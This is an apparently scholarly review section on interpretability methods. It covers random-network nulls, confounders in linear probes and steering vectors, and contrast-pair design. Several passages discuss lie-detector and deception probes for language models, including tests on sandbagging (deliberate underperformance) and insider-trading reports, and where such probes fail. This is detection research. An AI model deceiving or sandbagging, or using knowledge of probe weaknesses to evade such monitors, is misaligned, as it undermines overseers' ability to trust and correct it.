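Random labels can also test for other properties that a probe might exploit, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. Doing better than this control suggests that the probe uses more than position. Another control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests whether the probe can separate successes from failures there. All 50 probes in the main analysis were more likely than the shuffled control to rank a success above a failure, with an average difference in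 probability of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A researcher therefore has to choose the null according to the claim:

| Null | What it keeps | What a result above it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The association is not due to chance |
| Random label for each word | Which word each token is | The probe does more than memorise words |
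| Random weights throughout | The inputs, labels and architecture | Training strengthened the signal |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The above and the embeddings | The trained layers add to the embeddings |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | All the information in the layer | The signal is concentrated in single units |

A random rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units in the layer. An ordinary linear probe does as well after the rotation as before, so this null can't test a claim about what the layer contains, only a claim about one neuron. If a random mixture follows the label as well as that neuron does, the neuron is unremarkable.

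### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs do not use labels, so shuffling labels cannot test them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. They scored 100 latents per SAE with a common automatic method, in which a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes an explanation of it. The model then uses the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activate the latent.

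In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores at many layers. In the smaller models, random networks scored lower. The most informative comparison was a trained network in which each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, so the same word had no consistent representation. This network scored near chance. Latents were thus easier to explain in a random network with consistent embeddings than in a trained network without them.

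Part of the reason may be that random layers preserve sparse structure. Suppose an embedding is x = Dz, where each column of D is the direction of one feature and only a few entries of z are nonzero. Multiplying x by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few features active, so an SAE may be able to find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, and in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such functions seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

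Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can still find things in a trained network that they don't find in a random one, and they measured one difference. In random networks, a typical latent was active on only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In trained networks, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they followed meaning more than spelling. An average explanation score can hide this difference, because a latent that fires only on "the" is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

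*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One baseline froze the latents' directions at random values, and another froze the weights that determine when latents are active. In a third, the directions could be trained but had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a few latents had to predict a label. The third baseline could still learn a lot, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations are almost always close to perpendicular, so a turn of 37 degrees can carry a lot of information.

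### What beating a null leaves open

If a trained network scores above a suitable null, the difference is a finding about training, even when the null scores high. In the place-coordinate probes, for example, the random layers retained most of the geography in the embeddings, but the trained layers still did measurably better. Reporting both scores lets readers judge the size of the difference, which a p-value alone does not.

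The measured difference between trained and untrained networks also depends on how the random weights are chosen. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights on the same scale as the trained weights resembled the trained Pythia network more closely than a network with Pythia's actual starting weights did. A researcher who used only the starting weights for comparison would have overestimated what training added.

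*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls ruling out such artefacts "a low bar", partly because incompatible explanations can both pass this test, as in its example of a network with two pathways that can each produce the output alone. A confounder can also pass. Training could easily make a network better at recognising European place names, since that helps it predict text. A unit like B would then follow the labels in the toy dataset more closely than any unit in a random network, even though it represents Europe rather than the labelled concept.

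## When an association is real, what is it an association with?

A unit like B in the toy table, which tracks mentions of Europe rather than truth, could pass every test described so far. How much a confounder distorts the results depends on how unevenly the dataset distributes it across the two classes and how strongly the network represents it.

### How a confounder enters the difference in means

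Suppose a text's activations in one layer are

x = c × v_c + z × v_z + noise,

where c is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 otherwise, and z is 1 if it has the confounder and 0 otherwise. The vectors v_c and v_z are what the concept and the confounder add to the activations. Texts with the concept average v_c, plus v_z times the share of them that have the confounder. Texts without the concept average v_z times their own share. If the noise has the same average in both groups, the difference in means is

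v_c + [P(z given concept) − P(z given no concept)] × v_z.

If 90 percent of the true statements in a dataset mention Europe, and 10 percent of the false ones do, the bracket is 0.8. Suppose also that v_c has length 1 and that v_z is perpendicular to it and three times as long. The difference in means then goes 1 unit along the concept and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units along the confounder, so its length is √(1 + 2.4²) = 2.6. Its cosine with v_c is 1/2.6, or 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Its cosine with the confounder is 0.92, so a researcher who called this direction "truth" would be mislabeling a direction that mostly tracks whether a statement mentions Europe.

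| Confounder among texts with the concept | Confounder among texts without it | Multiple of v_z in the result | Cosine with v_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.32 |

Collecting more texts in the same way reduces the noise but leaves the bracket at 0.8. Balancing the dataset so that the confounder is equally common in both classes sets the bracket to zero and restores v_c exactly, even if the confounder is still common. Leaving the balance to chance works less well in small datasets. With 50 texts per class and a confounder in half of all texts, the confounder's share typically differs by about 0.1 between the classes, which gives a cosine of 0.96.

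The derivation assumes that the two effects are additive. If mentioning Europe changes the activations differently in true and false statements, balancing does not fully remove its effect.

Testing on held-out texts from the same source does not reveal the problem. Without noise, projections onto the confounded direction are 8.2 for true statements about Europe, 7.2 for false ones about Europe, 1 for other true statements and 0 for other false ones. The cutoff halfway between the two class averages is 4.1, so the classifier labels every statement about Europe true and all others false. It is right 90 percent of the time on new texts from the same source and 50 percent of the time on balanced texts. On a reversed dataset, where 10 percent of true statements and 90 percent of false ones mention Europe, it is right only 10 percent of the time. Accuracy far below chance on such a dataset is good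 evidence that a probe tracks the confounder.

### What a neuron seems to mean in different texts

The choice of texts also affects analyses without labels. A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most and look for a shared pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treating each of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final layer as a neuron.

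Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and reported a historical event. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

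To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
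|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random sentences rarely had a pattern, so the patterns were not just chance. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. Neurons also showed different patterns in different datasets, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

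Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow range of language. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, so the top sentences for one neuron come from different regions of activation space in different datasets. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the topic does not become more common along that direction. To test this, they compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours in activation space. The two ranges of similarity overlapped more for top sentences with a pattern than for those without one. The third cause is human error. The number of patterns found per direction ranged from 0.56 for one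 annotator to 1.6 for another.

Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, this held for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7 percent expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets, but most of the real trends in one dataset did not hold in all of them.

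Looking only at the highest activations also hides confounders. In the worked example, the highest-scoring statements are true and mention Europe, so they cannot show which property matters. Statements with only one of the two properties can show this, but they rank lower.

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to distinguish squares, ovals and hearts on images in which position matched shape about 60 percent of the time, with squares on the left. The six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. Among six images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left, and some were squares elsewhere. Position had apparently raised the scores of the other shapes and lowered those of the squares.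 Twelve images only illustrate the problem, but checking the middle of the range takes little work.

### A stress test of lie detectors

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test for confounders in probes that use a language model's activations to predict whether its answer is true. It covers eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

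To define truth when a model plays a role, they labelled an answer true if it agreed with what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and kept only questions the ordinary assistant answers correctly. A probe that tracks the role's beliefs instead may be measuring something meaningful, but it isn't measuring truth as this label defines it.

The models answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in one of 15 roles with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Von Klinski and colleagues scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a true answer above a false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one. On Llama, six of the nine probe versions scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

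In this dataset, however, the system prompt, which assigns the role, predicts the label perfectly. All true answers follow the assistant prompt and all false ones follow a role prompt, so the bracket in the derivation is 1. To remove this confounder, von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and false answers after the same role prompt. The score of one probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

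A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the probe tracks something false answers have more of. After a flat-earther prompt, the model is more likely to give the false answer, which also fits the instruction better. Von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets to test such explanations, each with one property that conflicts with truth.

The first tests likelihood, meaning the probability the model assigns to an answer. The prompt is a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the previous answers are wrong. By the last question, the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the right one in all 100 pairs.

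The second tests the role's belief. The system prompt might give the model the role of Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and allow answers that agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, then contradicts Nora's belief without breaking an instruction.

The third tests compliance with instructions. The model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer is (13), which breaks the rule, and the false answer is [11], which follows it. Other questions require round brackets, so the type of bracket alone does not show which answer follows the rule.

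The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows, with each probe described by its training data:

| Training data | Roles, separate prompts | Roles, same prompt | Likelihood | Role's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Factual statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
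| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
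| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance was the most common confounder. Eight of the nine earlier versions of the probe scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, and most of those ranked answers almost completely backwards. The ninth scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on the role's-belief test and on the original role data. Likelihood confounded fewer probes. Only one scored below chance on the likelihood test, and a closely related one scored not far above chance. Two probes scored perfectly on the likelihood test and still failed the compliance test, so likelihood alone cannot explain the compliance failures.

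The source of the confusion with compliance is less clear. When a user asks for a fact, a true statement also complies with the request, so the training data can mix truth with compliance. But the probe trained on statements with no instruction scored 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training a model to be honest may itself link falsehood to disobedience in its activations. If so, a dataset can contain the confounder even if its texts have no visible instruction.

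The results also depended on the model. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, only four of the nine versions scored below 0.5 for compliance. The same training data can therefore produce a probe that measures compliance in one model and truth in another, so researchers have to repeat the test for each model.

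Answers placed in a context where the model would not have given them could also have disturbed the probes. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false one is out of place. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there, against 0.328 after the role prompt, so unusual text alone does not explain its failure.

### Training a probe on decorrelated data

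Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Two thirds of the data were true and false statements in plain and negated form. The rest were questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. They recorded activations for both "Yes" and "No" and labelled "Yes" as true. In these examples, the true answer breaks the instruction and is also improbable, because the models gave the false answer more than 99 percent of the probability.

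Without these questions, a probe on the same kinds of statements scored 0.105 for compliance on Llama. Adding them raised that score to 1.000, even with no new topics, and raised the score on the roles with the same prompt from 0.885 to 0.975.

The perfect score for compliance is unsurprising, because the training data targeted that confounder. The role data are a better test because the probe was not trained on any roles, although likelihood and compliance are reversed there too. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 for every model, both with separate prompts and with the same prompt. On Gemma 3 with the same role prompt, it averaged 0.900, below an earlier probe's 0.934, and scored only 0.693 for the role of a wizard from Harry Potter.

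The new training data are not fully balanced. If every true statement counts as complying with a request for a fact, two thirds of the true examples comply, as do one third of the false ones. The difference between these rates is 1/3, so a difference in means would still contain a third of the compliance vector. The new probe is a logistic regression, which is fitted to separate the classes, and it can learn from the reversed examples that compliance doesn't predict the label.

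Passing the three tests does not prove that a probe is valid either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role prompt. Some other confounder must be responsible, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

### Concept vectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can perform without learning its concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, they trained an ordinary linear probe on ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They treated the probe's weights as a concept vector, the direction that supposedly represents the object.

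They then built a deliberately misaligned vector. For horses, they ran the first probe on more images without horses until it had falsely detected a horse in 50 of them. They trained a second probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from ordinary images without horses. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse, and its task was to detect whatever had caused the first probe's errors.

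On new images, half of which contained the object, the misaligned probes averaged 74 percent accuracy and the ordinary ones 81 percent. The cosine between the two vectors averaged 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as grass around horses. The accuracy figures show that a probe can score well without examples of its concept, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is weaker evidence. The false positives were images with high scores on the first vector, so the second vector would point partly the same way even if those scores were due to noise. Some false positives may also share real features with the object, as a cow does with a horse.

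In their other, more direct test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that did not contain the object. Accuracy fell from 83 to 55 percent for ordinary probes, barely above guessing, and from 80 to 54 percent for difference-in-means vectors. For probes trained to respond only where the object appears in the image, it fell from 63 to 59 percent. Some of the drop could be because the edited images look unnatural, but the much smaller drop for the last group suggests that the others relied heavily on backgrounds.

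Additional training images improved the ordinary probes but not the difference in means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If 99 of 100 horse images show grass, the one exception lowers the share with grass only from 1 to 0.99, so the average hardly changes. The exception can have a larger effect on a probe's weights because the probe is trained to classify it correctly.

### Can better statistics repair confounded data?

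Researchers can't always collect new inputs. If every true statement in their data mentions Europe and no false one does, the data fit a direction for truth and a direction for Europe equally well, and choosing between them requires an assumption. If instead 90 percent of true statements and 10 percent of false ones mention Europe, the two can be distinguished using the true statements that don't mention Europe and the false ones that do.

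If the researcher knows the confounder and has labelled it, the simplest fix is to discard texts until the confounder is equally common in both classes. For example, a dataset might have 100 true and 100 false statements, with only ten statements in each of the two smallest of the four combinations of truth and confounder. Keeping ten of each combination balances the data but leaves only 40 of the 200 statements, so chance correlations become larger.

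*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that addresses a bias in how probes are fitted and does not need confounder labels. When many sets of weights fit the training labels, standard methods select the smallest weights. A confounder vector three times as long as the concept vector needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, and because these methods penalise squared weights, it incurs a ninth of the penalty. A probe with enough columns can use the confounder for the 90 percent of inputs where it predicts the label and use noise to memorise the rest.

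Whitening removes this discount by centring the activations, decorrelating the columns and rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1. Dividing each column by its standard deviation is not enough, because a confounder spread over many correlated columns still has a large variance along its own direction.

One simulation used 1,000 inputs and a confounder that agreed with the label 90 percent of the time and had five times the concept's scale. Whitening nearly eliminated errors on balanced test data as long as there were fewer noise columns than inputs. With more noise columns than inputs, it still did much better than an ordinary probe.

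But the concept signal in the simulation was very clean, with noise only a tenth as large as the signal. A theorem by Holstege and colleagues shows how much this matters when there are more noise columns than inputs. After whitening, the confounder's effect on the prediction, relative to the concept's, approaches

ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²),

where σ is the noise in both signals relative to their size and ρ is the correlation between the confounder and the label. With agreement of 90 percent, ρ is 0.8. The ratio is 0.02 for a σ of 0.1 but 0.59 for a σ of 1. When the activations show the concept only dimly, the confounder adds information about the label, and a probe that predicts this dataset well has to use it.

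On real data, Holstege and colleagues measured accuracy for the combination of label and confounder where it was lowest. Whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs where the background predicts the type of bird. It also helped when the label was hair colour and the confounder was gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the label is the logical relation between two sentences and the confounder is the presence of a negation word.

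Whitening needs no labels for the confounder, but the confounder must have a larger variance than the concept. MultiNLI may not meet this condition, and Holstege and colleagues add that negation words may be needed for the task. A property's variance does not show whether it is a confounder or part of the concept. Whitening also needs enough inputs to estimate the variances, because it can inflate directions that contain almost nothing but noise. To limit this, Holstege and colleagues used an estimator that adjusts the extreme variances.

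*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* by Yoo and Skapars (2026) takes another approach by fitting the probe on a few well-chosen principal components. They trained deception probes on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other datasets. The two harder ones concerned reports about insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). An ordinary probe scored 0.706 and 0.606 on these, using the same measure as the lie-detector tests.

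Yoo and Skapars then searched the first 100 components of the role-play activations, adding one at a time if it improved the score on the target dataset. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. With weights still fitted only on role-play, the probe reached 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play activations therefore contained directions that work on other datasets, but the search needed labelled examples from the target datasets to find them, and a repair without new inputs was supposed to avoid collecting those.

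Ranking components using only the role-play data could not replace the search. Choosing the components with the most variance matched the search only on the third dataset, which was the easiest. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did about as well as using all the activations.

Yoo and Skapars got better results by using a language model to rate the components. For each component, the model compared the eight role-play examples with the highest activation to the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how likely that difference was to apply in other settings. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components closed 78 percent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search on insider-trading reports, and 25 percent on sandbagging. This method uses no target data, but it adds general information about deception from the language model. It also judges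 each component by its extreme examples from a single dataset, and the same procedure gave neuron 221 a different meaning in each collection of texts.

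## What does a contrast between paired inputs cancel, and what does it leave?

Whitening and component selection start from data that already contain a confounder, but researchers can keep many confounders out of the data by writing contrast pairs. The two inputs in a pair differ in the concept and agree in everything else. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" differ in truth but share the city, the length and the grammar, so none of these can explain a difference between their activations.

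### What the subtraction removes

Suppose the activations for the two members of pair i are

positive member = s_i + v_c + v_a + noise

negative member = s_i + noise,

where s_i is everything the two members share, v_c is what the concept adds, and v_a is what any other property adds if it always accompanies the positive member. Subtracting the second line from the first gives v_c + v_a + noise. The shared content drops out, and the researcher did not have to name it, label it or even know about it. But v_a stays at full weight, however many pairs the researcher adds.

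*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) points out that the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages. So if the other property accompanies the positive member in only some pairs, its weight is the same difference in shares as in the derivation for confounded datasets. Pairing changes only the data, by making that difference exactly zero for everything that both members contain.

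A contrast can easily leave a feature other than truth, as the statements about Paris show. Unit B in the toy table counts European place names, so it outputs 2 for "Paris is in France" and 1 for "Paris is in Peru". If every pair compares a European city's real country with a country outside Europe, unit B has an average difference of 1 and looks like a truth unit. Adding an equal number of pairs like "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in France", which give a difference of −1, would bring that average to 0.

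In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) steer an image generator by adding a vector to the activations that encode its text prompt, to bring out more of a concept. When their pairs for age contrasted "young woman" with "old man", the resulting vector changed gender along with age. To reduce this, they have a language model write balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person", and average only the activations of the words "young" and "old". In their example images, the new vector changes age with much less effect on gender. Restricting the average to those words may not be enough without balanced pairs, because in some text encoders a word's activations can depend on the words after it.

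### Topics in unpaired texts

Subtracting the averages of two unrelated sets of texts also cancels shared content, but only approximately. Suppose that, along some direction, content varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 5, and everything else varies with a standard deviation of 1. With 50 unrelated texts per class, the difference in means has a standard error of √(2 × (25 + 1)/50), or 1.02. With 50 pairs in which both texts have the same content, the standard error is √(2 × 1/50), or 0.20. Reaching 0.20 with unrelated texts would take 1,300 per class.

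This calculation assumes that both sets of inputs have the same mix of topics. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested what happens when the mixes differ. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and sorted the texts into five topics according to their activations. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics. In another of the same size, about 90 percent of the examples came from a single topic. A language model rated the steered text for the concept, relevance and fluency, and combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

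The basic vector was the concept's average activation minus the average of all the class averages. Its score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so the topic direction accounted for 72 percent of its squared length. Removing the topic direction using topic labels raised the score to 0.583. A projection that uses no topic labels reached a score of 0.543 and reduced the cosine to 0.071.

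The projection keeps directions along which the target class has large activations and the other classes do not:

1. Average the activations of each class, average those class averages to get the grand mean, and subtract the grand mean from every activation.
2. For each class c, compute the scatter matrix S_c, which is the average of xxᵀ over its centred activations x. For a direction w of length 1, wᵀS_c w is the class's mean squared activation along w. It is large if the class varies along w or lies far from the grand mean in that direction.
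3. Compute A = S_target − r × (the average of the other classes' scatter matrices). The number r sets how heavily activity in the other classes counts against a direction.
4. Find the k perpendicular directions with the highest values of wᵀAw. These are the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues.
5. Take the target class's displacement from the grand mean and keep only the part that lies along these k directions.

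In an invented example with one concept axis and one topic axis, the target class is displaced by 1 along the concept and 2 along the topic, so the displacement has a cosine of only 0.45 with the concept. The class also varies around its own average, with variances of 0.2 along the concept and 0.4 along the topic, so its scatter matrix has rows (1.2, 2) and (2, 4.4). The other classes cover many topics, and their average scatter is 0.2 along the concept, 9 along the topic and zero off the diagonal. With r = 1, subtracting this average from the target's scatter gives A, with rows (1, 2) and (2, −4.6). The topic entry has fallen from 4.4 to −4.6, and the best single direction is (0.95, 0.31), with a cosine of 0.95 with the concept. With r = 3, the cosine exceeds 0.99.

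The method succeeds here because the topic varies widely in the other classes. It would not remove a property found only in the target class, such as a formatting habit of whoever wrote those texts, because it could not distinguish that property from the concept. The recovery is less surprising because the experiment planted a confounder that the method is well suited to remove. In their main experiments, Xenos and colleagues chose r and k separately for each concept, based on the steered text's score. Using fixed values for all concepts lowered the score on AxBench by 0.14 to 0.19.

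There is some evidence that the projection also helps on ordinary datasets. With no skew planted in the data, it raised the AxBench score of a plain difference in means by 0.28 to 0.36 on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The gain could come from removing confounders, but removing noise might also contribute.

### Answer letters and principal components

Many contrast pairs for language models are multiple-choice questions with the answer filled in. In one example from Braun, the question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the behaviour of interest is a preference for quick rewards. Both members of the pair contain the same question and options, but one ends with the letter for the impatient answer and the other with the letter for the patient answer. The researcher records the activations at that letter.

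The question cancels, but the letters differ. Let the concept add a vector of length 1, and let the activations for "A" differ from those for "B" by a perpendicular vector of length 2. If A is always the impatient answer, every difference is (1, 2), with the concept first and the letter second. So is their average, which has a cosine of only 0.45 with the concept. If the letters alternate, the differences are as follows:

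| Pair | Letter of the impatient answer | Concept part | Letter part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 1 | −2 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 |

The average is now the concept alone. Alternating the letters also cancels the order of the options, because option A always comes first.

Some researchers use the first principal component of the differences instead of their average. Principal component analysis subtracts the average before it looks for the direction with the most variation. In this table, the subtraction removes the concept part, which is the same in every pair, and leaves letter parts of 2 and −2. The first principal component is therefore the letter, even though the letter parts cancel in the average. Skipping the subtraction would not help here, because the mean square of the differences is 4 along the letter and 1 along the concept.

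Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the mean difference with the principal component on Llama 2 7B Chat for seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking. They added each vector at layer 13 and measured the average probability of the letter that matched the behaviour. The mean difference did better for all seven, by 7 to 29 percentage points. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, the average was 86 percent with the mean difference and 64 percent with the principal component. The two kinds of answer in the corrigibility data differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the principal component. Im and Li explain this as a mismatch between the direction of most variance and the direction of the behaviour. Alternating letters would produce such a mismatch, but other differences between the questions could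 too.

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for moving each negative activation onto its positive partner, as measured by average squared distance. An average always minimises squared distance, so the result holds for any set of pairs, including a badly designed one. If A is always the impatient answer, the best vector by this measure is (1, 2), which includes the letter's contribution.

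### When every success has the same label

A similar problem arises when researchers contrast a model's right answers with its wrong ones. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked models whether a statement follows from a premise or contradicts it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered "entailment" to almost every item and misclassified all 4,957 contradictions.

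To correct this, Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from 100 contradictions that the model had classified correctly, with worked examples in the prompt, and 100 that it had got wrong. Since both groups are contradictions, the logical relation cancels. But every success ends with the output "contradiction" and every failure with "entailment", so none of the preference for a label cancels. They call this the label-outcome confound.

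On the original benchmark, the vector raised accuracy on contradictions to 100 percent. Other questions were unaffected, but only because the researchers had not applied the vector to them. They then tested cross-rule transfer by applying the vector to rules that the model already handled well. A vector that improves the model's reasoning should do little harm there, while one that pushes the model towards a label should make it give that label wrongly. On 500 questions whose correct answer was "entailment", the model got 498 right without the vector and 202 with it. All 298 errors with the vector were false contradictions.

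Other tests support this interpretation to varying degrees. In the most direct one, adding the vector only at the final label reproduced the full effect, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning recovered no contradictions. Adding a constant directly to the label's output score gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other tasks, but Yuan and Vlachos had chosen the constant to match the vector's effect. They also translated the vector for use in Qwen 3.5 9B, where accuracy rose from 6.2 to 96.6 percent. This fits a label direction common to both models, but a shared representation of contradiction might transfer equally well. Steering at layer 2 instead of layer 13 had a much smaller benefit and many side effects.

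In another control, they shuffled which answers counted as successes, and the resulting vector still turned "entailment" into "contradiction". Shuffling should cancel the label on average, but a small remainder is usually left. The method rescales every vector to a fixed length, which would restore that remainder to full strength. The vector would then push towards one label or the other by chance, so the result from a single shuffled vector is weak evidence.

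Changing the extraction method did not solve the problem. A vector from the first principal component reduced accuracy on the entailment questions to 44.2 percent. In a similar test with more natural sentences, a mean-difference vector reduced it to 35.4 percent.

Yuan and Vlachos write that steering strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to help and that no strength corrects the contradictions without harming the entailments. But their table lists perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse at 1.5, the strength they selected for steering. If the table is right, weaker steering might have corrected the contradictions without harming the entailments. Even that would not show better reasoning, because a constant push towards "contradiction" could make every answer correct if the model already leaned less strongly towards "entailment" on the contradictions than on the entailments.

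Yuan and Vlachos suggest three ways to build a better vector: balancing the labels among successes and failures, removing the directions that produce the label words, or swapping the labels in the templates. They present these as candidate fixes to be evaluated by cross-rule transfer, whereas the controls above only diagnose the fault. Balancing would be difficult for this model because it requires entailments that the model wrongly called contradictions, and the model got only about 30 of 11,427 entailments wrong.

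### When do paired differences agree well enough?

Even well-matched pairs may not yield a useful vector if the concept changes the activations differently in each pair. Braun examined this in a thesis, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of questions about behaviour, with 250 pairs per dataset. Braun measured the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average difference for its dataset. Datasets with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer test questions on which steering moved the model away from the intended answer. Overall, this happened on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. This is a trend across datasets in one model, so it does not give a cutoff for other models.

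Im and Li found a related problem. On questions where the intended answer was already the model's most likely answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points on average. The mean difference still gave the best overall results because it helped so much on the other questions.

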